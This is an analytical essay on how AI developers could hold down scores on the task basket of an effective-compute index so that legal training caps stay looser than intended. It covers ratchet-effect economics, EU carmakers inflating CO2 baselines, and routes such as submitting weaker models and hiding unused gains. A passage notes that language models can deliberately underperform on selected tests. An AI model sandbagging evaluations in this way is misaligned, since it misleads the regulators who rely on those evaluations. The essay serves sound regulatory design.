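# Manipulation of the task basket behind an effective-compute index for AI training caps

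## How the index sets the cap, and what a false reading does

A compute cap is a legal limit on how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a single AI model. Its supporters want governments to be able to hold back the most capable systems, which they regard as potentially catastrophic, and they limit computation because it is much easier to measure than danger. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out one version, in which states prohibit training runs above a given size and monitor the data centres large enough to host them. But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year.

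A regulator could lower the cap each year in step with gains in efficiency. The natural way to measure those gains resembles the way statisticians measure inflation. The regulator picks a set of tests, the task basket, and records how much computation developers needed in a base year to reach a given score on each. A year later it records how much they need now. The average of the ratios is an effective-compute index, and the regulator lowers the cap by that factor. No government operates such an index, and no developer has yet trained a model under one, so the evidence on how it would work comes from proposals, current AI measurement, economic theory and indices in other fields.

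The developers bound by the cap also build the models that the regulator tests. If they know the tests, they can make their models score badly on purpose. The index then shows less progress than has taken place, and the cap stays looser than the regulator intended. How much looser depends on the formula, the true speed of progress, and how much of the basket the developers suppress.

### Why a fixed cap loosens

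Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs while training a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from the speed of the machine: one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a total that would take half a million A100s a week to reach. Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can verify it.

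It is less clear where training ends. Pre-training is the large first stage, when a model learns from raw data; post-training covers the later stages that shape it for use. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, since fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total when they wrote and downstream developers repeat it many times. They also report that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If a regulator leaves post-training out of the cap but tests finished models, some of the efficiency gains it measures will therefore come from work the cap does not count.

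Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains it with a graph of capability against training compute. Models that share one recipe lie roughly on a rising line. A better recipe, such as a new architecture or cleaner data, moves the line left, so each level of capability takes less compute. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. If efficiency triples every year, a developer who stays exactly at a cap of 10^26 FLOP has the equivalent of 3×10^26 base-year FLOP after one year and 2.7×10^27 after three.

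Barnett argues that a regime banning large training runs must lower its threshold once dangerous models can be trained below it. He adds that as the compute requirement drops, training becomes possible on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and that if a single consumer graphics card were enough, regulating compute would probably stop working altogether. Lowering the cap accurately therefore delays the problem but does not solve it.

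### How fast efficiency rises

The standard historical estimate is that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance by about 3x a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It measured performance by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better), and fitted an equation that treats better algorithms as equivalent to steady growth in data and model size. The compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, or 1.8x to 5.3x a year. Epoch AI gives a much wider interval, 1.5x to 64x a year, after a recalculation on updated data. The 3x estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before developers began to train models to reason at length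 before answering. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar estimate of 3.5x by a different method.

In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind replaced perplexity with a capability scale built from 38 benchmarks and 179 models (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). They first estimated how much capability rises with training compute within a family of models that share a recipe, then counted any improvement at the frontier beyond what extra compute would explain as efficiency. Their central estimate is 6x a year, but the range across families runs from 1x to 50x. Only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, had enough data for the first step. LLaMA 2 implies about 4x a year and LLaMA 3.1 about 20x. The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it.

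MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives still higher estimates. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours strict limits on AI development. Its analyst compared the estimated training compute of models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on a composite of ten benchmarks. For each score level, the analyst drew a line through the successive models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed falls 16x a year on the median line and about 60x a year in an average weighted by the analyst's own judgement. The individual lines range from 2x to 30,000x. A critic commenting on the post argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. The analyst removed both, which left the median at 16x and cut the average to 44x, and the critic withdrew that claim. The critic's other objection stands.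 Later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, so part of the apparent gain may come from that tuning. The analyst forecasts 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

MIRI's figure describes catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an already attained capability falls. Catch-up is a closer match for a cap than growth at the frontier, which is what most people who quote an efficiency rate have in mind. A regulator who lowers the cap in step with efficiency is trying to keep developers at the capability that the original cap allowed in the base year, and so needs to know each year how much compute it now takes to reach that capability.

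Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, can distort catch-up figures. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the original training compute. If the regulator counts only the small model's compute, it records a gain of more than thirtyfold that depends on the large model's existence. A developer under a cap could still use that gain, since the large models of earlier years would remain available as teachers, but distillation does not take a developer past the teacher's capabilities. The index needs an explicit rule on whether the teacher's compute counts.

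The rate also depends on which developer's models are measured. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5x gain over its whole sample period to improvements that all developers shared, but finds that the compute needed for the same capability differs by up to 61x between developers. For modest capability levels, the compute needed fell by up to 8,000x. A cap based on an industry average would not fit any particular developer, and it would leave the most room for the most efficient one, which the regulator should worry about most.

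The estimates disagree enough to produce very different caps. The table starts with a cap of 10^26 FLOP and lowers it once, after one year, by each central estimate.

| Estimate | Annual gain | Cap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 3.3×10^25 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1.7×10^25 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, best guess including post-training | 10x | 1.0×10^25 FLOP |
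| MIRI, median | 16x | 6.3×10^24 FLOP |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | 1.7×10^24 FLOP |

The highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of twenty after a single year, and newer work has not closed the gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a rate equivalent to 2.5x a year, with a range of about 1.5x to 7.5x, and notes that published figures still disagree by an order of magnitude. His main source measures the cost of running models, which is not the quantity a training cap depends on. Few of these researchers would be surprised by a reading of 2x a year, so a regulator that gets a suspiciously low figure from its basket has no outside estimate precise enough to refute it.

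### The formula

For each task i in the basket the regulator fixes a score and calculates an efficiency multiplier:

m_i = C_i(0) / C_i(t)

Here C_i(0) is the training compute that reaching the score took in the base year, and C_i(t) is the training compute that reaching the same score takes in year t. If a coding test required 9×10^25 FLOP in the base year and requires 3×10^25 now, its multiplier is 3. The index E is the weighted geometric mean of the multipliers, with weights w_i that add up to one:

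E = m_1^(w_1) × m_2^(w_2) × … × m_n^(w_n)

and the cap in year t is the original cap divided by the index:

K_t = K_0 / E

The reading is the measured value of E. The true gain is what the regulator would find if every developer did its best on every task.

MIRI's own table illustrates the case for a geometric mean if each score level is treated as a task. The twelve levels yield annual gains between 2x and 30,000x. Their arithmetic mean is about 2,500x, almost all of it from one level whose line runs through a handful of unusual models. Their geometric mean is 30x, or 16x without that level. An outlier can therefore still distort the index, but the geometric mean keeps one bad measurement from cutting the cap to a thousandth of its value. However, it is more sensitive to low values. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and a few multipliers close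 to 1 pull it down further, which makes the regulator somewhat easier to deceive with low measurements.

Dividing the cap by a single number also assumes that an efficiency gain is worth the same factor at every scale of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this assumption as a condition for treating efficiency and compute as one product, but there is some evidence against it. In an experiment led by Hans Gundlach and described by Epoch AI, the transformer (the architecture behind current language models) needed 6.3x less compute than an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP, and 26x less at 3×10^16 FLOP. The experiment stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying the result to runs a hundred million times larger requires extrapolation. If gains grow with scale, easy tasks understate what a developer can do near the cap. The 8,000x fall at modest capability levels suggests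 the opposite. The safest course is to fix each score near the level that a base-year model trained at the full cap achieved, since the cap is meant to hold capability at that level.

### What a false reading does

Suppose a basket has ten equally weighted tasks, the cap starts at 10^26 FLOP, and the true gain over one year is 3x on every task. An accurate reading is 3, which lowers the cap to 3.3×10^25 FLOP. If three of the tasks falsely show no gain, their multipliers stay at 1. The reading is then 3^0.7 × 1^0.3 = 2.16, and the cap falls only to 4.6×10^25 FLOP. The overrun factor, which is the true gain divided by the reading, is 3 / 2.16 = 1.39, so developers may train with 1.39 times as much compute as the regulator intended.

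If the same three tasks go on showing no gain, the error compounds.

| Year | True gain since base year | Intended cap (FLOP) | Reading | Cap set (FLOP) | Overrun factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.3×10^25 | 2.16 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.1×10^25 | 4.66 | 2.1×10^25 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7×10^24 | 10.0 | 1.0×10^25 | 2.7 |

Effective compute at the cap, which a correct index would hold constant, grows by 39% a year. The cap itself still falls by more than half every year, so the regime would appear to work to an observer who watched only the cap.

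When developers hide the whole gain on a share s of the basket's weight for n years, and the true gain is g a year, the overrun factor is g^(s×n). Hiding the gain on one of ten equally weighted tasks makes the cap 12% too loose after a year at 3x. If three of the ten tasks instead show half their true gain, 1.5x in place of 3x, the overrun factor is 2^0.3, or 1.23. The rate of progress matters more than either the share hidden or the degree of suppression, because it is the base of the power. If the gain on three tasks is fully hidden for three years, the overrun factor is 7.9 at a true gain of 10x a year and about 40 at 60x. Researchers who disagree about the rate therefore also disagree about how much suppression can loosen the cap.

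The *Rosetta Stone* estimates give a rough sense of how serious a factor of 2.7 is. By those estimates, multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 0.17 units of capability, while the frontier advanced by about 0.55 units a year. Three years of suppression in the running example therefore equals three to four months of frontier progress at the 2025 pace, which is modest. At 60x a year, the same calculation gives more than a year of progress, which would defeat much of the purpose of the cap. Both conversions rest on the few LLaMA models behind the 6x estimate and could easily be off by half.

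The error in the cap is reversible, at least with a fixed basket. The formula compares each year with the base year, so if developers show their full ability on the three tasks in year four, the reading jumps to 81 and the cap immediately drops to its intended level. This late correction stops further training above that level, but it doesn't remove the models that developers have already trained. Barnett points out that a developer can copy a model's weights like any other file, and that convincing other states that every copy is gone may be infeasible.

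### Proposals for adjusting a compute threshold

Parts of this scheme have been proposed on paper, and one is already law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend that threshold when algorithmic improvements or better hardware make it necessary for the figure "to reflect the state of the art". It does so through delegated acts, which don't require a full legislative procedure. *Article 97* grants this power for five years from 1 August 2024 and extends it automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Act has no formula or task basket for updating the threshold, and exceeding it triggers duties such as model evaluation and incident reporting, not a ban.

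A duty to update the threshold leaves open whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower such a threshold as efficiency improves, and reasons to raise it, for example if models above the line turn out to pose little risk or if cheap computing brings too many small firms under the rules. They keep raw compute as the first filter because they consider effective compute a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. That judgement suits a reporting threshold, where an outdated number leads to some unnecessary paperwork or some missed oversight. But a regulator enforcing a cap meant to hold capability constant has to attempt the harder measurement.

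*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an index. The white paper, written partly by members of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, proposes that an expert panel regularly revise a limit on training compute. The panel would use a suite of broad capability evaluations and adjust the limit when a model reaches a given performance with less compute than the previous best. The paper rejects using such evaluations as the limit itself, because tests cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and it calls for "a substantial safety margin" until evaluations become more precise. It leaves open which tests to use and how large the margin should be. It treats the imprecision as ordinary measurement error, and its discussion of thresholds does not consider developers who deliberately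 underperform on the tests.

The idea of a basket appears most plainly in a comment on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post proposed that the largest training runs grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 58%, a year, from a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 2022 to 10^25 in 2027. This target ignores efficiency gains. If efficiency also tripled each year, effective compute would still grow almost fivefold a year. The commenter suggested limiting the yearly rise in average scores on a basket of leading benchmarks, which would base the limit on capability itself. In the replies, someone compared this to the way economists measure inflation and proposed combining the two, with the basket adjusting a direct limit on training compute. The comparison also points to a risk, since governments have falsified price indices, as Argentina's did between 2007 and 2015.

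Once a high score also lowers the limit on a developer's next model, it is no longer safe to assume that the developer wants accurate results on record. The same commenter saw no incentive to cheat, because developers already rank their models against each other on benchmarks and so want those results to be accurate. That is a fair description of a market in which high scores win customers and investors, and it explains why most worries about today's benchmarks concern inflated scores.

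## Working out why and how a developer would lower the reading

A developer has an incentive to perform below its ability if good results now will lower its own cap later. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

### The ratchet effect

Early discussions of the ratchet effect concerned Soviet factories. In *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, Bhaskar recounts that if a factory met or exceeded its plan, planners raised its target for later years, so the manager had less reason to try hard. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) regarded the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. He worked out how a manager would weigh the reward for producing more now against the harder targets that follow.

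A simple version of the calculation gives an idea of how strong the effect can be. Suppose a factory earns a bonus b for each unit it produces above its target, and each year the planner moves the target a fraction λ of the way towards actual output. One extra unit today earns b. It also raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on, and each increase costs the factory some of its later bonus. At an interest rate r, these later losses add up to b × λ / (λ + r), so the factory keeps only

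b × r / (λ + r)

If the interest rate is 10% and the planner closes half the gap between the target and actual output each year, the factory keeps 17% of the bonus. The planner therefore pays the full rate for effort but creates only that fraction of the incentive.

A compute cap would ratchet harder than the factory's target, which drifts back down when output falls. Once a regulator has seen a developer reach a score with a third of the compute, it knows this is possible and has no reason to raise the cap again. The lower cap would then restrict the developer in every later year.

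Weitzman's factory responds to a fixed rule. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, instead model a planner that makes no promise about the future and uses whatever it has learned. The model has one planner, one firm and two periods. Only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. The planner sees output but not cost, pays a lump sum plus a bonus for each unit, and revises the payment after the first period.

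If the first period reveals that the firm is highly productive, the planner sets the second payment to just cover the firm's costs. If the planner is still unsure, it has to pay enough to keep a weak firm in business, and a strong firm keeps the difference. A strong firm therefore weighs the profit it gives up now by producing only as much as a weak firm would against the surplus it keeps later if the planner still thinks it may be weak. When the present loss is small, the firm always hides its strength. When the loss exceeds the largest surplus it could keep, it never does. In between, it hides with some probability, so a planner who sees low output can't tell whether the firm is weak.

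In their worked example, costs rise with the square of output. H is the true productivity of the strong firm, and L is that of the weak firm it imitates. Suppose the planner pays the same bonus in both periods, and low output convinces it that the firm is weak. The firm's present loss divided by its later gain is then (H − L) / H. A firm that is 25% more productive than it pretends loses 20 cents now for each dollar it gains later, and one that is three times as productive loses 67 cents. Hiding is profitable in both cases unless the firm discounts the future heavily, but the firm loses less per dollar gained when it hides a smaller improvement. A regulator should therefore expect developers to make small understatements more often than they pretend to have made no progress.

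The same comparison applies to an AI developer. Suppose that showing its full ability on three of the ten basket tasks would bring a developer $200 million in extra sales this year. Suppose also that next year's cap, which would be 1.39 times too loose if it held back, is worth $300 million more to it than the correct one. (Both sums are invented.) If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents to the developer today, holding back costs $200 million and earns $270 million, so it holds back. If the looser cap is worth only $200 million, it earns $180 million and the developer does better to show what it can do. In general, holding back pays when

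d × G > S

where S is the present loss, G the later gain and d the value today of a dollar next year. Nobody has measured G for any developer.

There is some experimental evidence that competition weakens the ratchet effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) studied markets in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. They found substantial ratchet effects without competition and almost none with it, whether conditions favoured the firms or the workers. This result probably doesn't carry over to a cap. A worker can leave a firm that exploits what it has learned, while a developer has only one regulator unless it moves somewhere the cap does not reach. Developers do compete for customers, which raises S, but that is a different kind of protection.

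### European carmakers and the 2021 baseline

The closest real case comes from the European Union's limits on carbon dioxide from new cars. Carmakers were suspected of reporting higher emissions than they had measured, because the reported figures would set the starting point for later targets. In Volkswagen's diesel fraud, by contrast, cars looked cleaner in the laboratory than they were on the road.

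From 2020 the law required new cars to average 95 grams of CO2 per kilometre across the EU, with a target for each carmaker adjusted for the weight of its cars. The figures came from a laboratory test dating from the 1970s, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). By 2017 its results were almost 40% below real emissions, according to *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. That year the EU began replacing the NEDC with a stricter test, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). Until the end of 2020, each new car's certificate gave both values.

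The Commission wanted the next targets to be percentage cuts, 15% by 2025 and 30% by 2030, from the level of 2021. That level had to be translated from the old test into the new one. The Oeko-Institute, in *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans*, set out the formula for each manufacturer:

2021 target (new test) = 2020 target (old test) × 2020 emissions (new test) / 2020 emissions (old test)

If a carmaker's cars averaged 100 grams on the old test and 120 on the new one, its target of 95 grams would become 114. If it declared 125 grams on the new test, the target would be 119. Declaring higher emissions on the new test in 2020 did not endanger its compliance that year, because the 2020 target still used the old test. Carmakers thus had a reason to aim for high figures on the new test and low figures on the old one.

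In July 2018 the Commission said this was already happening. According to Müller (2018), in *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets*, carmakers were declaring emissions on average 4.5% higher than the values they had measured, and up to 13% higher for some models. Officials also saw "some evidence" that carmakers configured vehicles differently for the two tests. The industry and climate commissioners had set out the details in a letter and a paper to the EU presidency and members of the European Parliament. The campaign group Transport & Environment published them in *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests*. It reported that carmakers switched off the function that stops the engine when the car stands still, adjusted the gear-shift patterns, and ran tests with depleted batteries.

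The carmakers denied it. Germany's industry association told the news agency AFP that reporting higher emissions "would be counterproductive". Volkswagen pointed out that independent institutions carried out its tests, and the owner of Peugeot and Citroën said that it published its emissions data. There was also a legitimate reason to declare a little more than the measured value. The rules required a margin for uncertainty, which Suarez and colleagues put at 1% after a single test and at zero after three. A cautious firm might add something in case an inspector later tested one of its production cars. But declared values were 4.5% above measured ones on average, and three times that for some models, which is a lot to attribute to caution.

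An over-declaration of 4.5% would have raised the baseline by the same proportion. A 15% cut from that inflated baseline is an 11% cut from the true one, and with a 13% over-declaration it is only a 4% cut. Transport & Environment claimed that the manipulation would reduce the stringency of the 2025 target by more than half. That would require the whole baseline to be about 9% too high, so the changes to the tests would have to inflate it by roughly as much as the declarations did. The group's estimate may be right, but the 4.5% over-declaration is not enough to establish it.

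Commission officials proposed calculating the targets from measured values, and the EU adopted this fix in April 2019, before the baseline year began. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) requires a cut of 15% from 2025, 55% from 2030 and 100% from 2035, relative to the 2021 fleet target. Carmakers had to send the Commission the measured value of every new car they registered in 2020, and Suarez and colleagues used data on 11.4 million cars to calculate a baseline of 110.1 grams. The resulting targets are 93.6 grams for 2025 and 49.5 for 2030. If carmakers had still been over-declaring by 4.5% in 2020 and the declared values had been used, the 2025 target would have been about 98 grams.

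The fix only partly solved the problem. The targets for 2021 to 2024 still rest on declared values, so a firm that over-declared in 2020 could meet its 2021 target partly by declaring accurate figures again. The formula for 2025 also divides the measured result of the new test by the declared result of the old one, which carmakers already had a strong reason to keep low. Measured values are corrected for energy flowing into or out of the battery, which should remove most of the benefit of starting the test with a flat one, but using them doesn't by itself prevent a carmaker from testing an unfavourable version of the car.

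Regulators expected carmakers to understate emissions, so the rules barred them from declaring less than they had measured, but no such rule stopped them from declaring more. AI testing has a similar gap, because concerns about it focus on inflated scores rather than lowered ones.

A regulator of AI training would also be in a weaker position than the Commission was. The car test produced two figures for the same vehicle, and the Commission could discard the one the carmaker had chosen. An AI test produces only a score, with no underlying figure to use instead. If a developer has trained a model to be weak at a task, even a perfectly accurate test of that model gives the wrong multiplier.

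### What holding back costs, and who gets the benefit

Carmakers also had a reason not to inflate their figures. Transport & Environment observed that cars with higher emissions are taxed more, so a carmaker that inflated its figures alone would make its cars more expensive than its competitors', and concluded that the carmakers must have colluded. That conclusion does not follow, because each carmaker's target for 2021 to 2024 used its own ratio of new to old test results, so a firm that inflated its figures got the whole benefit for those years. From 2025, the individual ratios feed into one target for the whole EU fleet, so a firm that inflates alone shares that part of the benefit with other carmakers.

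An AI developer that lowers its score immediately loses the sales, investment and reputation that a high score brings, but only if customers see the same result as the regulator. The loss would be large if the regulator published a weak score for a flagship model, and close to zero if the score stayed confidential or belonged to a model that nobody buys. This deterrent to manipulation therefore depends on how closely the tested model resembles the one on sale, and on how much buyers care about the tasks in the basket.

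How much of the later gain goes to the developer that holds back depends on how the regulator combines results. Suppose five equal developers face a common cap, all have truly achieved a 3x gain, and the regulator takes the geometric mean of their results on each task. If one developer shows no gain on three of the ten tasks, the reading is 3^0.94, or 2.81, and the cap is 7% too loose. That developer bears the full cost but gets only a fifth of the loosening (measured in logarithms) it would get if the regulator used its results alone, and its rivals get the same looser cap at no cost. With the invented sums above, its later gain falls from $270 million to about $54 million, against a cost of $200 million.

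The regulator could instead count the best result any developer achieves on each task, so that one honest developer undoes suppression by the other four.

| Developers holding back on three tasks | Reading, average of five | Overrun factor | Reading, best result | Overrun factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.81 | 1.07 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.14 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
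| 3 | 2.46 | 1.22 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 1.30 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 1.39 | 2.16 | 1.39 |

The last row shows the dangerous case. If all five firms hold back, each gains $270 million at a cost of $200 million, even though no firm would hold back alone. Because they face the same decision every year, they may manage to coordinate without ever discussing it. A regulator that publishes each developer's results makes this easier, since every firm can then check whether the others are holding back.

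Developers are also far from equal, as the 61x spread in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* suggests. Suppose the leader has achieved a 3x gain and everyone else 2x. If the leader hides its gain on three of the ten tasks, the best remaining result on those tasks is 2x, the reading is 2.66, and the cap is 13% too loose. Hiding it on all ten makes the cap 50% too loose. Because the index uses the best result, a leader can loosen the cap by no more than the size of its lead. That lead is small in a close race but may be very large when one firm has a method that nobody else knows. Weaker firms have no motive to expose the hidden gain, because the lower cap would bind them too.

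The regulator could also base each developer's cap on that developer's own efficiency. This would avoid the poor fit of an industry average, but each developer would get the whole benefit of suppressing its own reading, as carmakers did under their individual targets between 2021 and 2024. A common cap based on the best result creates better incentives, but less efficient developers will find it very tight.

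### Goodhart's law and the basket

Suppression is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and people now usually say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial kind requires someone to be trying to defeat the measure.

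Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Any measure equals the thing of interest plus some error, so selecting the highest values also selects for errors that push the measure up. An index that counts the best result on each task has this flaw. If five equal developers each produce a multiplier that is off by 20% in a random direction, the best of the five will usually be too high, and the cap will fall too far, which is unfair to the developers.

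In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that held in the ordinary range fails outside it. A coding test may track general ability among base-year models but stop doing so once every model solves nearly all of it, or once developers use training methods that nobody had tried when the regulator chose the test. Similarly, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the scale of training, so a comparison at small scale would have understated the advantage at large scale.

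Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure and expects the thing it measures to change too. Scores on a biology test and general scientific ability rise together because both reflect better training. A regulator that tried to slow progress by keeping biology texts out of training data would lower the biology score and the reading, but general ability would continue to grow. Conversely, a developer that drills its model on the basket tasks raises the reading and tightens its own cap without much improving what the model can do.

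Suppression is a form of adversarial Goodhart, in which another party with its own goals knows what the measure is and acts accordingly. Most discussions of adversarial Goodhart concern people who push a measure up, such as schools that teach to the test, and the suggested remedies are checks for results that are too good. Whoever runs an index for a compute cap also needs to check for results that are suspiciously bad.

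Noise, saturated tests or a change in training methods can each produce a low reading without any dishonesty, so a regulator shouldn't treat a low reading as proof of suppression. Each of these causes still calls for a repair to the basket, and an innocent explanation doesn't prove that the cap is right.

### Larsen's objection to effective FLOP

Thomas Larsen, a researcher who writes about AI policy, objects to counting effective compute at all, mainly because the quantity depends on the benchmark used to calculate it and the people who use it often don't name one. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers, for example, improves its results on many tasks but leaves its perplexity unchanged, so an efficiency gain can be large on one measure and zero on another. He finds company safety policies similarly vague. One from Anthropic names a measure but leaves the baseline techniques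 and the scale unclear, and one from OpenAI called for new evaluations after a twofold increase in effective compute without defining the term.

Larsen concludes that companies should usually refer to benchmark scores directly, for example by running thorough safety tests after every 5% improvement on a simple benchmark. He accepts that a developer can manipulate a benchmark more easily than a count of operations, but argues that effective compute is no safer. A developer could make its model "perform poorly on the relevant benchmark" and claim that effective compute had not grown, even if the model were plainly more capable in general.

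Larsen was writing about triggers for safety tests, but his objection applies more strongly to a legal cap, where a developer gains more from a poor score. The objection is correct but incomplete. An effective-compute index depends on its tests whatever formula it uses. An index that leaves its tasks, base year and scale vague invites the confusion he describes, whereas a basket at least states them.

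But his alternative would be worse for a cap. If the law limited benchmark scores directly, a developer that could hold its scores down would face no limit. Under the index, the law still limits raw compute, which a regulator can count, and the scores determine only how fast that limit falls. A developer that held down its scores on every task in the basket would bring the reading down to 1 and keep the original cap of 10^26 FLOP. That is bad, but it is the same result as a fixed cap with no index. The reading should not go below 1, because the methods of the base year remain available.

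### The routes a developer could take

A developer can lower the reading by choosing what it trains, which model it submits, how the test runs, and which of its methods it uses at all. These choices differ in what the developer gives up and in the evidence they leave.

A developer's first opportunity to lower the reading is during training. Safety researchers have shown that a developer can reduce one ability and leave the rest intact. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material on dangerous uses of biology out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models lacked the hazardous knowledge and showed no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text.

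That experiment is limited as evidence about suppression. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers removed a body of knowledge, which is easier to separate from the rest than a skill such as reasoning or programming. The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A test of specialised facts is therefore much more vulnerable to filtering than a test of general skill. But interfering during training also costs a developer the most, because it weakens the product and loses customers who wanted that ability.

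A developer can lower the reading more cheaply by submitting a model weaker than its best, since it loses no sales so long as customers get the better one. Developers usually have several models, including versions for internal use, and the regulator tests only those it sees. The car rules contain a lawful example of how much the choice of what to test can matter. Carmakers group similar vehicles into families, and normally test the members with the highest and lowest energy demand and interpolate for the rest. Suarez and colleagues note that a carmaker may instead give every member the value of the worst one.

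A developer that controls the test conditions can also influence the result, because the same model scores differently with more or less time, tools and expert help. Researchers have shown that language models can deliberately score below their ability on selected tests.

### Gains kept unused

A developer can also discover a more efficient method and temporarily leave it out of every model. It then has no stronger model for anyone to find. The true gain is what developers could achieve at their best, so the reading is still too low and the cap stays loose.

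Larsen deals with this problem in a separate post, *Preliminary analysis of capping pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. It responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to limit AI companies to a certain perplexity in pre-training. This would cap a score, with only one test in the basket. Larsen thinks the proposal may be incomplete and open to gaming, and he expects it to build up what he calls "algorithmic overhang", the gap between what companies can train and what they have trained, but he would still support it.

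An overhang is dangerous because a developer can use all of it before the index catches up. In the running example, three years of hidden gains on three tasks leave the cap at 1.0×10^25 FLOP when it should be 3.7×10^24. A developer that had held back its better methods could then put all of them into one training run at the loose cap, with the equivalent of 2.7×10^26 base-year FLOP. The next reading would correct the cap, but only after the model had been trained. The regulator should therefore worry about the total hidden gains as well as each year's error.

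An accurate index can also leave an overhang. Larsen points out that a company that uses all its methods but keeps shrinking its training runs can end up with idle hardware, and a correctly falling cap requires those smaller runs. If training efficiency truly improves 3x a year, a developer that trained at the full cap in the base year would be allowed only one twenty-seventh of that compute for a single run three years later. If it still owned the chips, it could resume much larger runs as soon as the cap lapsed or enforcement failed. Larsen says only a permanent limit on some resource would avoid overhangs entirely, and he gives destroying part of the world's AI computing power as an example of how extreme such a limit would be.

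He would favour the perplexity cap much more if it came with measures against unused progress. He suggests moving compute away from research and requiring companies to wait before they use new models internally. Both would slow the discovery of better methods, and he expects them to limit gaming as well. This seems right for the index too, because a developer with less compute for experiments has fewer gains to hide, regardless of what the regulator's tests can detect. However, such limits need their own monitoring, and research consists of many small runs, which are harder to count than a few large ones.

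### Suppression and honest specialisation

A multiplier can stay flat without any scheme by the developer. A company that sells programming tools may put all its effort into code and let its results on history or medicine stagnate. Another may leave hazardous biology out of its training data for the reasons that O'Brien and colleagues had. Both choices are deliberate and lower the score on some basket tasks, but neither is meant to loosen a cap. Such a choice is suppression only if it was made for that purpose, so the useful question is whether the developer would have done the same if the task had not counted towards the index.

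If one developer of five neglects three tasks of ten for innocent reasons, an average of the five makes the cap 7% too loose, just as if the developer had cheated. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know the motive to set the cap. It needs the motive only to punish someone, and it should then demand much stronger evidence, because a penalty for weak results would otherwise fall on every firm that concentrates on what it does best. Counting the best result on each task removes most of the problem with specialists, since a programming company's neglect of medicine doesn't matter if another developer takes medicine seriously.

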